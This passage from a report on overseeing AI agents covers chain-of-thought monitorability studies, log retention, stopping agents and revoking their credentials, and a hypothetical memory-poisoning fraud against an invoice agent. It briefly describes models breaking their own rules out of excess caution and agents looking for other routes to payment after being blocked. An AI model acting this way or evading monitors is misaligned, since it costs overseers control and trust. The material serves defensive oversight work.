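Even a trace that causes an action may contain faulty logic. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and checked each step. The models contradicted their stated decisions in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. But their decisions did not always follow from their reasoning. In 218 of 1,928 decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave reasonable estimates and the correct rule, then broke the rule, nearly always by being too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved these errors.

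An invoice agent could likewise write "refer any changed account to a person" and then pay a changed account without doing so. In Wang's work, software that tried to infer each decision from free text reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases, mainly because it picked out options the model had considered and rejected. Logging the agent's decision in a separate field avoids this problem.

### A warning sign, not testimony

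Reasoning traces can be worth monitoring even when they are incomplete. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) accepts that nobody can take a trace at face value but argues that it may still contain enough to catch problems. METR compares the trace to a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, so a model that needs it for a complicated fraud may leave evidence there.

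OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning trace detected behaviour such as cheating much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning usually made detection easier. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests may not represent real misconduct. Customers who receive only summaries or encrypted blocks instead of the full trace can't run such a monitor themselves.

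Hint experiments may also make reasoning traces look less reliable than they are. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman (2025) reports that models given more room to reason mentioned the hints more often, in up to 90% of traces in some settings. A hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the model doesn't mention it.

The argument against relying on reasoning traces is that people tend to trust a plausible explanation more than they should. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that traces often differ from a model's decision process, partly because models use shortcuts they don't write down. Monitoring traces may also become less effective as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor.

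These positions are easier to reconcile in practice than in theory. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are improper, and a monitor reading the traces flags 60 of them along with 198 proper payments. A flagged payment then has a $60/258$, or 23%, chance of being improper, compared with 1% for payments in general. An unflagged payment still has a $40/9{,}742$, or 0.4%, chance. A company therefore has good reason to hold flagged payments, but it should still compare the unflagged ones with the vendor record.

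### How much to log, and for how long

Experts disagree about how much of an agent's logs and reasoning traces to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. OpenAI's guide for security managers recommends keeping the references and decisions needed for a review while minimising or redacting sensitive content.

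A fuller log would help if the agent had behaved strangely for no visible reason. But it would also gather private data from many systems in one place, since traces can repeat medical details and passwords. The company can't inspect encrypted traces before storing them. OpenAI's approach looks sufficient for routine payments, because the sample record identified the fraudster's email without storing the email's text or the agent's reasoning.

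*Beyond Predictable Paths* refers to a minimum log retention period of six months and notes that nobody has yet studied the trade-off between retention and privacy in depth. In the Hartwell case, 21 days passed between the email and the payment. If Hartwell complains 20 days after the payment, the investigator needs records that are 41 days old.

| What the company keeps | What remains when Hartwell complains | Main drawback |
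|---|---|---|
| Everything for six months | Both tasks in full | Holds six times as much private text as a 30-day limit |
| Everything for 30 days | The payment, but not the task that created the false memory | Slow attacks outlast the log |
| Action records for six months, traces and full text for 30 days | Records of both tasks and the payment's trace | The email has to come from the mailbox, if it is still there |
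| Action records for six months, full text only for flagged tasks | Records of both tasks, and the email's text if a monitor flagged it | No text from incidents that went unnoticed |

The third option is a reasonable compromise for many companies. They could also store a fingerprint of each document, so that an investigator could confirm that the email in the mailbox is the one the agent read. When somebody suspects an incident, the company should suspend automatic deletion for the affected tasks.

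### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Stopping an agent ends its current work, and revoking its credentials removes its authority to use other systems. OpenAI warns that doing one doesn't accomplish the other.

If the company shuts down the invoice agent, a credential it passed to another service may remain valid, and a payments agent that already has its instructions could keep paying. Some products can also start new work on a schedule. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores scheduled jobs and delegated tasks separately from its conversations, so responders should look for those too.

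If the company instead revokes the payment credential, the agent can't request new payments, but a bank may still process the ones it has already accepted. The agent keeps running and can still send email or read contracts with other credentials. It may look for another way to pay, as agents did after hitting obstacles in the incidents described earlier.

Responders therefore need to do both and then check in the affected systems that the work has ended. OpenAI recommends stopping a single task and revoking the narrowest affected authority where possible. For the invoice agent, that might mean suspending payments while it keeps sorting incoming bills.

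### The Hartwell incident, from complaint to review

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. In this hypothetical case, the accounts department receives Hartwell's complaint and sees from the record that the payment went to an unfamiliar account.

The security team first stops the agent's payment tasks, freezes any pending transfers, and revokes the agent's payment credential. It checks in the payment system that no related credential still works. The accounts department immediately asks the bank to recall the $4,800, because the chance of getting it back may fall with every hour.

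To contain the problem, the team blocks the fraudster's account and searches the log for other payments to it. It copies memory note 88 before removing it, to preserve the evidence. It also looks for later notes based on the same false information and for other agents that might have received it. If another agent shares the memory, suspending only the invoice agent would leave the cause in place.

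To repair the damage, the company restores the memory from trusted records, pays the real Hartwell, corrects its accounts and checks whether the agent sent the fraudster any data. In an interview with IT Brew's Higgins, Arvind Parthasarathi, who runs the security firm CYGNVS, listed the questions a company has to answer when an agent reaches employee data: whose data it was, whether European privacy law applies, and whether the company must notify a regulator. Somebody should be responsible for these questions from the first day, given that OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency in the Medicare case.

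The reviewers then find from the policy decision in the record that a false note could redirect money because the payment system never compared the two account numbers. The company changes the payment tool to take the account number from the vendor record, then repeats the attack with a harmless test invoice before restoring the credential.

Agents can help search the logs, but OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to containment steps that each company has approved in advance, and leaving unclear or serious cases to people. It also recommends practising the response before giving an agent broad autonomy. A drill might reveal that only one employee knows how to revoke the payment credential.

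### Unknown agents and what surveys can show

A company can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. OpenAI advises keeping an inventory of all agents, including those in pilot projects, that lists each agent's owner, purpose, permitted actions and the systems it can reach.

Surveys suggest that many companies are far from this. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes a March 2026 briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, in which only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The briefing also says 86% of organisations had no visibility into their AI data flows and estimates that the average enterprise has 1,200 unofficial AI applications. That estimate may include applications that are not agents, such as employees' personal chatbot accounts.

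According to the briefing, 80% of organisations reported risky agent behaviour, including unauthorised access and improper exposure of data. Help Net Security does not give the survey's sample size, question wording or sponsor. It does name the source of another finding, an EY survey in which 64% of companies with annual turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures.

The consortium promotes a security standard for agents, also called AIUC-1. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, written by a member, argues that existing standards have not kept up. More than 40 security executives contributed to the briefing, as did a Stanford laboratory led by Sanmi Koyejo, a co-founder of the AI security company Virtue AI. Their experience is relevant, but some of them benefit if companies see agents as a serious risk.

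Other surveys report similar percentages. SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* reports that 88.4% of organisations had at least one agent-related security incident in 12 months. In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers mentioned at the start, three in four reported an AI-related issue or warning sign. The similarity means little because the surveys counted different things ("risky behaviour", "incidents" and "warning signs"), none of which has to be a breach.

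The percentages are also shares of companies, not of agents. As with repeated attacks, a small risk per agent adds up across many agents. If incidents are independent, a result of 80% implies a yearly risk per agent of 80% if every company has one agent, but only 1.6% if every company has 100. Readers can't distinguish these cases unless the surveys report the number of agents, and preferably the number of tasks.

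Finally, companies can report only the incidents they notice. Anthropic had reached two organisations that its test agents broke into, and neither was aware of the intrusion, so both might truthfully have answered "no" to a survey. A company that improves its logs may report more incidents the following year even if its agents behave better. SecureWorld reports that up to 72% of a group confident in its controls had experienced unauthorised data access, though agents did not necessarily cause it.

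Koyejo told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies yet compare incident rates between companies that use detailed technical standards and those with broader policies. Estimating how often agents cause breaches would require confirmed breaches with a known cause and a count of the tasks that agents completed without a breach.
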